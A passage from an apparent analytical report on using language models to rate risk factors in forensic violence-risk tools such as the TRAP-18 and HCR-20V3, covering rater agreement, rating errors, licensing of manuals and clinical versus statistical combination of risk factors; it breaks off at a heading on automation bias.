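The two humans agreed on 8 of the 10 characteristics. Each marked four present and six absent, so by chance they would both mark a characteristic present 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both mark it absent 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6). Chance agreement is therefore 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 = 0.58.

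With the original wording, ChatGPT-4o and the linguist each agreed with the psychologist on 8 of 10 items, but the model's kappa was 0.62 and the linguist's was 0.58. The model's was higher only because it marked six items present, which lowers chance agreement to 0.48. The model and the linguist agreed on 6 of 10 items, for a kappa of 0.23. Ten items are too few for a stable kappa. If the linguist had changed only her rating of pair bonding, her kappa with the psychologist would have risen from 0.58 to 0.80.

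The linguist and the psychologist disagreed about how to interpret two items, not about the facts of the case. Mr Z. had married and divorced four times. The linguist rated failure of pair bonding absent because he had married, though she noted that his relationships did not last, and the psychologist rated it present. The psychologist also thought that sending emails one way was not dependence on a virtual community, while the linguist counted the emails and social media posts. The teaching guide supports both readings of this second item, because its name refers to dependence but its definition includes ordinary internet use such as email.

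ChatGPT-4o made a clearer mistake on item 3. The definition requires that the person wanted to join a group and then either rejected it or was rejected by it. The model marked the item present because nothing showed that Mr Z. had successfully joined an extremist group, which is true of nearly everyone. A clinician who compared the justification with the definition would notice the error, which is a good reason to require a justification for every rating.

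The researchers blamed the item's negative wording and changed "failure to affiliate" to "rejection by". The model then rated item 3 absent, as both humans had. But its ratings of items 4 and 10 also changed, although the researchers had not reworded those items. Its kappa with the psychologist fell from 0.62 to 0.48, while its kappa with the linguist rose from 0.23 to 0.31.

### Repeated runs and the temperature setting

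Acklin and colleagues then ran the same case five more times with the original wording. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.69 across the runs for the warning behaviours and 0.67 for the other characteristics. Only two of the five runs matched the humans on all eight warning behaviours, so the perfect agreement in the main comparison was partly luck. Of the other three runs, one missed fixation, one added identification (seeing oneself as a warrior or an agent of a cause), and one added last resort (believing there is no choice but to act now).

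The differences would have mattered little in practice for Mr Z, because the teaching guide calls for active management when even one warning behaviour is present, and every run identified at least two. For someone with one doubtful warning behaviour, however, one run could lead to active management and the next to monitoring only.

With the same wording each time, the model rated criminal violence present in one of five runs and dependence on a virtual community present in three. The earlier changes in those ratings may therefore have been ordinary variation rather than an effect of rewording item 3. The model also rated items 3 and 6 present in all five runs, disagreeing with both human raters. Running the model again would alert a clinician to the unstable ratings but not to the disagreement on items 3 and 6.

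The researchers write that they set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at 0 it should always choose the most likely one. The only method they describe is asking for that setting in the prompt, but software passes temperature to the model as a separate parameter, which a request in the prompt doesn't change. The researchers themselves suggest that ChatGPT-4o may not have applied the setting. The runs therefore can't show how consistent the model would be at a temperature of 0.

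The experiment was also limited to one man, and nobody compared the ratings with what he later did. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the psychologist, who was one of the paper's authors. Another author, Reid Meloy, owns the TRAP-18 and earns income from its licence. The instrument was a poor fit for Mr Z. because he had no ideology, and the researchers think this may partly explain the weaker agreement on the longer-standing characteristics.

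### Absent, unknown and not documented

The prompt allowed ChatGPT-4o to answer "unknown", but also told it to "rate as absent if evidence for a factor is not clear", which leaves very few cases to rate as "unknown". According to the teaching guide, the absence of some items is protective, so missing information in the file could count in the person's favour.

For Mr A., "absent" ought to mean that somebody looked for the factor and found evidence against it. Perhaps staff asked him every month about violent thoughts, he denied any, and nobody on the ward saw signs of them. "Unknown" would fit if the night nurse had recorded a threat, he denied making it, and nobody had yet found the later review. "Not documented" means the file doesn't mention the factor, as might happen with childhood trauma if nobody ever asked about it.

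The clinician can accept a well-supported "absent", but should look for more evidence about the disputed threat and ask Mr A. about his childhood. If the system reports all three as absent, the clinician has no prompt to do either. The HCR-20V3 partly avoids this problem by including a middle rating and allowing a factor to be omitted. In Minoudis and colleagues' data, personality disorder most often lacked a rating, although every man had been diagnosed with one or had significant symptoms. The researchers estimated missing ratings statistically. That is reasonable for studying a group, but an estimate based on other men's ratings wouldn't tell Mr A.'s team whether he had suffered trauma.

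The instruction to prefer "absent" has some merit. It makes a model less likely to infer a risk factor from hints, and without it a cautious model might answer "unknown" to every difficult item. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both problems. A trained actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia. From the videos, 108 clinicians, most of them in training, rated 100 symptoms as absent, present or not assessable, and ten language models did the same from transcripts. Three experts agreed on the reference ratings.

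GPT-5.1 matched the experts on 72 per cent of ratings, against 68 per cent for the average clinician, but its mistakes were different. Lenz and colleagues compared the clinicians' most common rating for each symptom with the experts' rating and counted 69 errors in 300. In 44 of these, the clinicians gave a definite answer ("absent" in 28 cases) where the experts thought the symptom was not assessable. GPT-5.1 made 84 errors, including 33 of that kind. It also made the opposite mistake 28 times, calling a symptom not assessable when the experts thought it was absent.

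An instruction like the one Acklin and colleagues used would have corrected those 28 ratings. But the published figures imply that GPT-5.1 correctly gave a rating of "not assessable" about 35 times, and the instruction would have made those ratings wrong. Overall accuracy would hardly have changed, and the clinician would have lost the list of what they still needed to ask about.

Nine of the symptoms, such as restlessness and blunted emotional expression, are rated by watching the patient. GPT-5.1, which had only transcripts, sensibly marked 17 of the 27 ratings of these symptoms as not assessable. A system rating Mr A. from his file would likewise depend on what staff had noticed and written down.

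Lenz and colleagues also simulated using GPT-5.1 to settle disagreements between pairs of clinicians, who differed on 35.5 per cent of ratings. For the depression interview, picking one of the two ratings at random was right 42 per cent of the time. Using GPT-5.1's rating instead raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, and using a board-certified clinician's raised it by 21. For the schizophrenia interview, the gains were 11 points with GPT-5.1 and 18 with the clinician. These results probably overstate GPT-5.1's performance, because the researchers chose it as the best of ten models on the same three interviews.

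### Rating symptoms from real interviews

Chen, Horga and Escola (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini on interviews with 409 people at high risk of developing schizophrenia. The model rated 24 symptoms from 1 (not present) to 7, and the researchers compared its ratings with those already in the dataset. For the English transcripts, the intraclass correlation for total scores was 0.73 when the interviewer had worked through a set list of symptoms and 0.42 when the interview was open.

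Chen and colleagues describe the better result as close to human reliability, citing an ICC of 0.70 from 1993. Their own ICC of 0.73 is for the average of several ratings, which is higher than the ICC for a single rating. With two raters, the single-rating equivalent is 0.73 / (2 − 0.73), or about 0.57. The 1993 study didn't specify which form it used, so the two figures may not be comparable.

The open interviews did slightly better on another measure. For the typical symptom, 88 per cent of ratings from open interviews were within one point of the reference, against 84 per cent from structured interviews. That standard is easy to meet in this group. The average total was 38 across 24 symptoms, or about 1.6 each, so a model that rated every symptom 1 would often be within a point.

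The model underrated symptoms in the open interviews, with an average total of 28. The researchers think this was partly because people often didn't mention symptoms they weren't asked about. The model had no rating for "unknown", so it gave those symptoms low scores. In the structured interviews, it was better at rating what patients reported, such as guilt, than what an interviewer would have to observe.

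The model was more accurate when it had a person's previous transcript and score as well as the latest transcript. Among 153 people with at least two visits, its typical error was then 6.3 points, against 7.2 for simply repeating the previous score. With the latest transcript alone, it did worse than repetition. Giving a system Mr A.'s last ratings might therefore make its new ones more accurate, but it could also carry an old mistake into the next review.

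Models can also overrate symptoms. Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, ran 11 models on 678 partial transcripts from the same research programme. The most accurate, Llama-3.3-70B, identified 93 per cent of the cases that met the criteria for high risk of psychosis but wrongly flagged 42 per cent of those that didn't. Two experts examined the 15 ratings that differed most from the researchers' own. In about half, the model had treated an unusual but normal experience, such as feeling mistrustful after being badly treated, as a symptom. Mr A. has good reason to mistrust staff who once wrongly accused him, and a model that hadn't seen the review could easily rate his mistrust as paranoia.

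The experts also checked a tenth of the model's written summaries. In 2.7 per cent of those, an unsupported statement had affected the score. Usually the model claimed that an experience had distressed the person or disrupted their life when the person hadn't said so. Distress and disruption are among the scoring guide's criteria, so the model had in effect treated part of the definition as evidence that the case met it. Linking the model's statements to their sources would expose such claims.

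A total score can be accurate even when individual item ratings are wrong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, ChatGPT's total scores on a depression scale agreed closely with the reference scores, but its ratings of individual items contained recurrent errors. SPJ assessors don't base their conclusions on a total, so they need each rating to be right.

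### Licences on manuals

A model needs an instrument's definitions to rate its items. Like ChatGPT-4o with the TRAP-18, o3-mini could not reliably list the 24 symptoms it was supposed to rate until Chen and colleagues put the full rating instructions into the prompt. They also had to add that a score of 1 meant "not present", because the instructions didn't say so. Definitions don't help every model, though. In Lenz and colleagues' test, adding them raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 70 to 72 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 67 to 62 per cent.

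Some of these manuals are commercial products. Using the TRAP-18 requires a licence and training from its publisher, MultiHealth Systems. Acklin and colleagues had permission because the owner was one of them. A hospital may be licensed to use a manual with patients but not to copy its text into a prompt, especially if the prompt goes to an outside company. Zhu and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A hospital that did the same could keep both the manual and Mr A.'s file on its premises, but would still need to check that its licence allowed the copying.

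The hospital could write its own short guide instead. Its legality may depend on how closely it follows the manual, and it may leave out the notes that help raters with doubtful cases. Giving the model only the instrument's name would be riskier. The model might use an older version's definitions or make up its own, and the resulting ratings would look no different from properly made ones.

Licensing can also make independent testing harder. Researchers testing how well a model rates the items in a commercial instrument may need permission from the instrument's owner or publisher, who has a financial interest in the result.

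## Weighting and combining the risk factors

Two patients can have identical presence ratings but pose different risks. Suppose Mr B., on the same ward as Mr A., also has a psychotic illness, two past assaults and a history of stopping his medication. An assessor gives both men the same rating on all 20 HCR-20V3 factors. Mr A. was psychotic and had stopped his medication at the time of both assaults. Mr B. was taking his medication and thinking clearly, and each time he hit a man who owed him money. If a nurse watches both men take their medication before an outing, the risk from Mr A. falls sharply but the risk from Mr B. hardly changes.

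Weighting means deciding how much each factor counts in the individual case. The assessor would rate response to treatment as highly relevant to Mr A.'s violence and of low relevance to Mr B.'s. Integration, the next step, means combining the weighted factors into an explanation, which would start with untreated psychosis for Mr A. and with money for Mr B.

Acklin and colleagues leave both weighting and combining the risk factors to the professional. A full argument for this would need three premises: the relevance of a factor differs from person to person, so a general rule can't determine it; staff need a formulation to manage the risk, and a score doesn't give them one; and clinicians combine the factors at least as accurately as a rule would. Without the last premise, a hospital could take the level of risk from a formula and ask its clinicians only for the management plan.

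### Combining ratings by a rule

In mechanical combination, a fixed rule joins the ratings, whoever made them. The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Each x is the rating of one factor (0, 1 or 2), and each w is that factor's weight. If every weight is 1, the score is the sum of the ratings. Developers can also estimate the weights from data on people whose later behaviour they know, so that factors more closely linked to violence count for more.

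The Oxford Mental Illness and Violence tool (OxMIV) is a recent example. According to Fazel and Scola in *Violence Risk Assessment*, its developers, who included Fazel, used data on more than 75,000 people with severe mental illness in Sweden. A clinician enters 16 facts, such as age, previous violent crime, past drug or alcohol misuse and recent antipsychotic treatment. The tool gives the chance of violence within 12 months as a percentage, capped at 20 per cent because its estimates are less accurate above that. Fazel and Scola complain that SPJ instruments take up to 16 hours to complete, sort people only into low, moderate and high risk, and predict less well in ordinary practice than in research. They present OxMIV as an addition to clinical assessment, mainly for general psychiatry.

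No such rule can distinguish Mr A. from Mr B., because their ratings are identical. Every choice of weights gives them the same score, and so would any machine-learning model that used only the same 20 numbers. Telling them apart requires another input, such as whether the person was off medication at the time of each assault.

The assessor's relevance ratings could also be used as weights. If low relevance counts as 1 and high relevance as 3, a presence rating of 2 for response to treatment adds 6 points to Mr A.'s score, where the factor is highly relevant, and 2 to Mr B.'s, where its relevance is low. The clinician would then weight the factors, and a rule would combine them. This would go against the HCR-20V3's guidelines, but it shows that weighting and combining can be separated, although the proposal assigns them together.

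A rule with weights estimated from a large group applies the group's average to everyone. Suppose stopping medication raises the chance of violence by 20 percentage points in half of all patients, who resemble Mr A., and has no effect in the other half, who resemble Mr B. The rule adds 10 points for every patient, so it is always wrong by 10. A clinician who adds 20 points for the patients who seem like Mr A., and none for the rest, is either right or wrong by 20. Statisticians often judge such estimates by their squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes. The rule's squared error is 100 for each patient. The clinician's average squared error is 400 × (1 − p), where p is the share of patients sorted correctly, so it is lower than the rule's only if p is above 0.75.

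A clinician who sorts only 60 per cent of patients correctly could still improve on the rule by making smaller adjustments, adding 12 points for patients who seem like Mr A. and 8 for the others. This would reduce the average squared error from 100 to 96, a gain too small to matter on a ward. The premise that a risk factor's relevance varies between patients therefore supports leaving the weighting to clinicians only if they are good at recognising when a factor is relevant. Researchers have seldom checked whether they are, and *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* found 21 studies of version three, of which four examined relevance ratings.

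### Clinical and statistical prediction since 1954

Since Paul Meehl published an influential comparison in 1954, psychologists have argued about whether formulas predict better than clinicians. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* summarises the main reviews that followed. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies and found statistical predictions about 10 per cent more accurate than clinical ones overall, and much more accurate in roughly a third of the comparisons. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) put the advantage at 13 per cent across 67 studies, and 17 per cent for violent or criminal behaviour.

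SPJ dates from the 1990s, so few of the studies in the 2000 review could have tested it. In 2021, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the systematic reviews behind the belief that structured risk judgements are better than unstructured ones, and found that none had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgement. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89 per cent had serious flaws in their methods. Many used a legal or administrative decision as a stand-in for a clinician's judgement.

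Viljoen and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, included only studies that tested both methods directly. Across 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgements, the tools' total scores predicted offending, including violent offending, significantly better than unstructured judgement did. This is good evidence for using a fixed list of risk factors. It is also evidence for combining the ratings mechanically, because a total score does this even when the ratings come from a structured professional judgement (SPJ) instrument. The meta-analysis does not show how well assessors do when they rate the list first and then reach their own conclusion.

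Reviews mostly find that structured professional judgement (SPJ) and actuarial instruments predict about equally well. According to Palo Alto University, Guy's 2008 survey of 113 studies found this particularly when researchers used the assessors' summary ratings instead of item totals. In 2011, Singh, Grann and Fazel found the two types comparable across 68 studies with 25,980 participants. A follow-up in 2012 also found no significant difference by type. On average, 41 per cent of the people whom the violence tools classed as high risk went on to commit violence, while 91 per cent of those classed as low risk did not.

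Equal performance is enough to support the premise that clinicians combine risk factors at least as well as rules do, but some of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the result. Singh and colleagues reported in 2013 that studies by a tool's designers found predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies did. In 25 of the studies a designer was among the authors, and none of these disclosed a conflict of interest. The higher figures appeared for both kinds of instrument, so they don't favour either, but they make the published results less reliable.

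Two other findings suggest that careful weighting may add little to prediction, whether a clinician or a model does it. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed studies of people discharged from forensic care. Palo Alto University's *Exploring Tools to Evaluate Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatric Contexts* reports that several tools performed similarly in that review, including the full HCR-20 version two and the H10, which uses only the HCR-20's ten historical items. The clinical and future items, which require the most interpretation, apparently added little. Silva cites a 2005 study in which random combinations of risk factors were as useful as standard instruments.

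Risk factors tend to occur together. A man with an early history of violence is more likely to have lost jobs, misused drugs and dropped out of treatment, so a score that gives too little weight to one of these will pick up much of the same information from the others. This overlap is less helpful for managing risk. Staff deciding whether supervised medication will keep Mr A. safe need to know which of his problems led to the assaults, and they can't learn that from a score that ranks him correctly for the wrong reasons.

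### Final judgements against total scores

SPJ's defenders can cite a study that compared final judgements with scores from the same ratings. Researchers followed 100 patients found not guilty because of a mental disorder and released from a forensic hospital in 1996 or 1997. Two trained raters with master's degrees completed version two of the HCR-20 from the files as they stood at discharge, then judged each patient's risk as low, moderate or high. Other staff, who had not seen the ratings, searched criminal and clinical records for violence. Over an average of about three and a half years, 22 per cent of the patients were violent, counting threats and attempts.

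Both raters assessed 50 of the patients and agreed on the overall risk for 35. Neither rated a patient low risk when the other chose high, and their weighted kappa was 0.61. They agreed far less on the five items about the future (ICCs from 0.01 to 0.54), even though these should have informed the overall rating. They may have relied mainly on the historical items, most of which they rated consistently, or each may have formed an overall impression of the patient that no single item captured.

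The final judgements predicted violence with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.74, depending on the type of violence. The researchers then fitted a statistical model using the historical, clinical and future subtotals. Adding the final judgement significantly improved the fit, and the judgement was more strongly related to violence than any of the subtotals. This was a fairly demanding test, because the software calculated the weights for the subtotals from the known outcomes.

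The result supports the premise that clinicians combine risk factors at least as well as rules do, and suggests that they do better. But only 22 patients were violent, and the subtotals predicted violence less well than in some earlier studies, which made them easier to improve on. The researchers worked at Simon Fraser University, which publishes the HCR-20, so the finding about designers' own studies is relevant. The study's design also can't show why the judgements helped. The raters may have weighed the 20 factors well, or noticed something in the file that none of the factors covers.

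If the clinician noticed something outside the list, their contribution would resemble an override, in which a professional changes the risk level that a formula has produced. In Meehl's classic example, a man goes to the cinema every week, so a formula gives a high probability that he will go tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The equivalent for Mr A. might be learning from a letter this morning that his brother has reported him to the police. No instrument has an item for that letter, but any sensible clinician would postpone a visit to the brother.

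Clinicians can also see exceptions to the formula where there are none. Suppose a formula classes 200 patients as low risk, 20 of whom (10 per cent) will be violent, and clinicians move 20 of the 200 up to high risk. If two of those 20 become violent, the clinicians have done no better than choosing at random, and 18 people have lost leave unnecessarily. If eight do, the overrides have found 40 per cent of the violent patients while restricting only a tenth of the group.

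Clinicians are mostly under pressure to raise the risk level. Silva writes that in his services it feels as if there is "only punishment for failure", which makes professionals more averse to risk. He also thinks disgust at a patient's crime can lead them to form an opinion first and find the evidence for it afterwards. The two raters in the study of 100 patients were working from old files for research and would not have been blamed for a wrong answer, whereas a clinician deciding whether to recommend leave for Mr A. would be. The study's good results may therefore not carry over fully to practice.

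### Whether formulation helps to prevent violence

SPJ's developers designed the method to prevent violence, and accurate prediction is only part of that. Nathan and Bhandari (2022), in *Risk assessment in clinical practice*, argue that a list of risk factors is of limited use until somebody explains how they interact in a particular patient. Their invented example is Tom, a 37-year-old in hospital after an overdose. He drinks heavily, his relationship has broken down, and he says he will throw himself off a motorway bridge if the staff don't admit him. A formula could include the drinking, the overdose and the end of the relationship. But what Tom does next depends partly on how the staff respond, so the assessment has to consider what they might do as well as Tom's own characteristics.

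Nathan and Bhandari go further and say that probabilities from groups of patients are meaningless in a unique clinical situation, because nobody can repeat Tom's evening many times and count the outcomes. They want clinicians to describe the circumstances that would increase the danger instead of estimating how likely it is. This argument probably rules out too much, since the belief that Tom's drinking matters also comes partly from studies of other people. A panel that refuses Mr A. leave because he might be violent is acting on some estimate of likelihood, even if nobody writes it down, and an unstated estimate is harder to check. Their practical point is sounder, because a team told that Mr A. has a 12 per cent chance of violence still has to choose a threshold for refusing leave and can't learn from the figure what would lower the risk.

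Formulation is therefore the natural place to look for an advantage over a score, but there is very little evidence that it provides one. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*, which covers research up to June 2018, found one study of version three that examined formulation, and it rated the quality of the written formulations. Across all versions, only one study tested whether using the HCR-20 affected violence. After staff on one wing of a maximum-security prison received training, assessed the residents and drew up management plans, the average number of violent incidents fell from 14 a year to 5.

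This fall is hard to interpret because there were only 47 residents and no comparison wing. Staff may have introduced the HCR-20 after an unusually bad year, or a few violent men may have moved elsewhere. The training alone could have made staff more attentive. Silva cites the only randomised trial he knows of that tested whether an SPJ tool reduces violence. It used a different instrument, the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability (START), with forensic outpatients, and the result was negative.

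Of the 191 studies of HCR-20 version two, 176 used numerical scores and 40 used the final risk judgement in any form. The reviewers who counted them conclude that this research mainly supports using the HCR-20 as an actuarial tool. A hospital that cites the research to justify having clinicians combine the risk factors is therefore relying largely on studies of summed scores.

Silva's objection is more basic. He calls formulations and scenarios "rhetorical devices requiring empirical validation", and thinks people accept them because stories are satisfying. Mr A.'s formulation attributes his violence to untreated psychosis. His four quiet years on medication fit that explanation, but they could also be due to living behind locked doors, without alcohol, among staff trained to calm people down. Leave would test some of these explanations for the first time.

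Silva would abandon both the risk categories and the narratives, and put the effort into treatment. A less drastic response would be to write formulations that staff can later check against what happened, such as "Mr A. will become suspicious within weeks of missing his tablets, before he threatens anybody." This also tells staff what to watch for. The argument for having a clinician write the formulation is that the clinician has met Mr A. and can ask him about it. There is no evidence yet that clinicians' formulations lead to less violence than a machine's formulations or no formulation at all.

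### Clinicians' measurements in a statistical model

Comparisons of clinicians with formulas often treat measuring the relevant facts and combining them as one job. Jack Sawyer in 1966 and Hillel Einhorn in 1972 separated the two and found that experts' measurements combined by a rule can do best. Applying this to risk assessment would reverse Acklin and colleagues' division. The clinician would interview the patient and rate the factors, and a model would turn the ratings into a level of risk.

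A large study of suicide risk tested something close to this arrangement, although a common description of it suggests that the models searched health records for things the clinicians missed. Psychiatric Times' *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings* (2026) reports that clinicians' estimates reached an AUC of 0.60 in emergency departments and that adding machine-learning models with up to 87 predictors from health records raised this to 0.76.

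Bentley, Kennedy and colleagues used assessments of 89,957 patients by 2,577 clinicians at 12 hospitals between 2019 and 2023. The clinicians had asked about suicidal thoughts, plans, behaviour and intent, recorded risk and protective factors, and then rated the overall risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers compared that rating with models that combined all the recorded items, and checked which patients came to an emergency department after a suicide attempt within 90 days. The models' 87 predictors were the items that the clinicians themselves had filled in during the assessment, according to Nonacs's *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* (2025) and Becker's Behavioral Health's *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds*.

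| Setting | Patients with a recorded attempt within 90 days | AUC of clinicians' overall rating | AUC of best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The clinicians collected useful information but, by this measure, used it poorly in their overall rating. This is the most serious evidence against the premise that clinicians combine risk factors as well as rules do, because the model and the clinicians worked from the same assessment. The clinicians had the added advantage of having seen the patients.

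Part of the gap may arise because clinicians answered on a four-level scale, which produces many ties. If a clinician rates two patients as moderate risk and only one later attempts suicide, the pair earns half credit in the AUC. A model that gives that patient 3.1 per cent and the other 2.8 per cent earns full credit. Asking clinicians for a percentage might have raised their AUC even if their reasoning stayed the same.

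Treatment also distorts the comparison. A clinician who rates a patient as high risk may admit them and so prevent a suicide attempt, and the study then counts a good rating as a false alarm. This affects the models' figures too, because the models are trained on what happened after staff had intervened. A model could learn that patients with a detailed suicide plan seldom attempt suicide, but only because staff usually admitted them. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit would remove the protection that made those patients appear to be at low risk.

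The study also concerned suicide attempts in general hospitals, where the models could learn from nearly 90,000 patients. A forensic hospital may have a few hundred patients and a handful of assaults a year, which is much less data to train a model on. Suicide attempts, like violence, are also so rare that most of the people even a good model flags will not attempt suicide.

The source of the information may matter more than whether a clinician or an AI combines it. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) studied emergency patients, of whom about 13 per cent attempted suicide within a month and 22 per cent within six months. Clinicians' assessments alone predicted attempts over six months with an AUC of 0.60, and health records with 0.65. Patients' own answers to questions reached 0.77, and adding the other sources raised this only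 to 0.79. Mr A. wants leave, so he has more reason than most of these patients to give reassuring answers, and self-report would probably be less accurate for him.

For SPJ, these studies suggest a modest role for a rule, applied after the clinician has finished so that it doesn't influence the first judgement. Software could add up the presence ratings and report, for example, that the assessor chose low risk when patients with similar ratings were usually judged high. The assessor would then have to find the reason for the difference. In Mr A.'s case there may be a good one, such as four years of reliable treatment, but if there isn't, the rule has caught a mistake.

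### Three language models against three criminologists

Unlike a formula, a language model has no weights for each risk factor fixed in advance. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (Farber, 2025) compared three clinical criminologists with the versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini available in September 2024. Each criminologist had at least eight years' experience and a current HCR-20V3 certification. Each of the six assessors rated the overall risk in all 10 synthetic cases from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

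The models gave an average rating of 3.4 and the criminologists 2.8. The models also agreed more with one another, with an ICC of 0.79 against 0.56. In their written reasoning, the models brought up past events more often. They mentioned prior violence an average of 7.3 times, against 4.3 for the criminologists, and substance abuse 6.7 times, against 3.3. The criminologists recommended gradual reintegration about twice as often, while the models tended to recommend intensive treatment and psychiatric monitoring. In one case, a criminologist noted that the patient's impulse control had improved over the past six months, while Claude wrote that his recurring history of violence indicated a high risk.

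Farber concludes that the models weighted historical factors almost twice as heavily. Counts of how often the models mentioned each factor can't establish that, because a model can mention a factor without giving it much weight. A model that writes a longer answer will also probably mention more factors of every kind. To measure the weighting, a researcher could give the models two versions of a case, one with the six months of improvement and one without, and compare the ratings.

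The comparison was also less equal than it looks, because the criminologists were certified in the HCR-20V3 and the models never had its manual. According to a December 2025 correction, the models worked from general instructions about professional judgement. The manual includes an instruction to consider recent change, which may explain some of the difference, and a model given the same definitions might have rated the cases differently.

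Several of the published numbers are also impossible. With 30 ratings in each group, every percentage should be a multiple of 3.33. The paper reports that 7.7 per cent of the models' ratings were low and 14.6 per cent high, which would be 2.3 and 4.4 ratings. Only one of the ten percentages in the two distributions corresponds to a whole number of ratings. The models' five percentages would fit 130 ratings exactly. They also give an average of about 3.28, lower than the 3.4 reported elsewhere in the paper. One criminologist's ten ratings had an average of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 0.8, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2.1 to 3.3, but the paper prints 2.45 to 2.95. The direction of the results may still be right, but the figures are too unreliable to estimate how much more cautious these models were.

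Even with correct figures, the higher ICC would not show that the models were more accurate. Suppose four patients' true risk levels are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three models each rate them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The models agree perfectly, so their ICC is 1, but all 12 ratings are wrong. Language models learn from much of the same text, and if that text contains more about old crimes than about quiet recovery, they will tend to make the same mistake. Three clinicians with different training may disagree more but be closer to the truth on average, because some of their errors cancel out.

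Poor agreement between the human raters is still a problem. If two criminologists give Mr A. a 2 and a 4, at least one of them is wrong, and his leave may depend on which of them assesses him. Farber suggests that the models' consistency could counteract drift in human judgement, and acknowledges that the humans might have been too optimistic. The cases were invented, so there are no real patients to follow up to find out who was right.

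Farber prefers that the AI produce a baseline score and the clinician then refine it. This raises a separate problem, because people tend to stay close to the first number they see.

### A prototype that writes the formulation

A later system for the TRAP-18 goes beyond the limit that Acklin and colleagues set. *AI-Enabled Forensic Risk Assessment*, a paper from the 59th Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, describes a prototype that simulates a full evaluation. It codes the indicators and justifies each rating, then estimates probabilities and writes a narrative formulation. The paper reports high consistency with human raters on the warning behaviours and strong agreement between different models. As in Farber's experiment, agreement does not show whether the risk estimates are correct. Agreement on coding is also weak evidence of the formulation's quality, because two assessors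 with the same ratings can explain a case in different ways.

The prototype's probability estimates are Bayesian, meaning that they start from a prior probability and update it with each piece of evidence. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common the evidence is among people who go on to attack than among those who don't. Suppose one in 10,000 people who come to the authorities' attention would carry out an attack, and a particular warning behaviour is 50 times as common among attackers. Seeing that behaviour in someone raises their probability of attacking from 0.01 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

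Both inputs are hard to obtain for terrorism because attacks are so rare. The indicators also overlap. A man who emails a bomb threat may show both leakage and a directly communicated threat. If the calculation treats these as independent and multiplies by 50 twice instead of once, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 20 per cent, although both indicators come from the same email. The calculation has to allow for such overlaps, which requires data on how often the indicators occur together in attackers and non-attackers. Without those data, a person or the language model has to supply the numbers by judgement, so the weighting depends on that judgement even though a formula produces the result.

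One advantage of writing the formula down is that a psychologist who disagrees with a likelihood ratio of 50 can change it to 5 and see how the result changes. This is not possible with a colleague's intuition. It is also harder with a narrative formulation from a language model, because the reasons in the text may not be the ones that produced the rating.

### Reproducing the experts' conclusions

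Researchers can also train a model on experts' past reports to learn which evidence predicts the experts' conclusions. *Large language model approach to uncover reasoning patterns in forensic psychiatric assessment* did this with 253 reports from Finland's largest forensic hospital. The reports assessed whether a defendant was criminally responsible for a past act, not whether he would be violent in future. The researchers divided each report into nine sections, used a language model to convert each section into 768 numbers, and trained a classifier to distinguish the 107 defendants whom the experts had found not responsible from the 120 found responsible. The other 26 had reduced responsibility.

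The psychiatric assessment alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.90, the psychological assessment with 0.88 and earlier records with 0.83. Criminal records and legal documents did little better than chance, at 0.56 each. A model that combined the sections, leaving out the experts' conclusions, reached 0.94, while the conclusions section alone reached 0.99.

The researchers suggest that the gap between 0.94 and 0.99 may reflect a human capacity to weigh conflicting evidence and infer what is left unstated. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the conclusions section states the verdict. A classifier that reads "not criminally responsible" doesn't need to integrate any evidence. The gap therefore can't show how much clinicians add by combining the evidence.

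The 0.94 is also less impressive than it first appears, because reproducing most of the experts' verdicts takes very little weighing of one factor against another. Of the defendants found not responsible, 84 had a schizophrenia spectrum disorder, compared with fewer than five of those found responsible. A rule based only on this diagnosis would match the experts in at least 200 of 227 cases, or 88 per cent.

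Many patients on Mr A.'s ward have the same diagnosis, so no single diagnosis would sort them in this way. A model trained on past HCR-20V3 reports might still learn to predict whether an assessor would rate him low, moderate or high. It would learn from the assessors' opinions rather than from what their patients later did, so if the assessors had overrated the risk of men who were really like Mr B., the model would too.

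## How machine-prepared evidence influences the clinician

Leaving the weighting to the clinician protects Mr A. only if the clinician can still disagree with what the machine has prepared. Suppose a system summarises his file, stating in the first line that he threatened someone on the ward, and suggests rating violent ideation as present. The psychologist is free to reject both but may see no reason to. Researchers have studied how people respond to such help, mostly among doctors making diagnoses.

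### Automation bias, anchoring, confirmation bias and loss of skill

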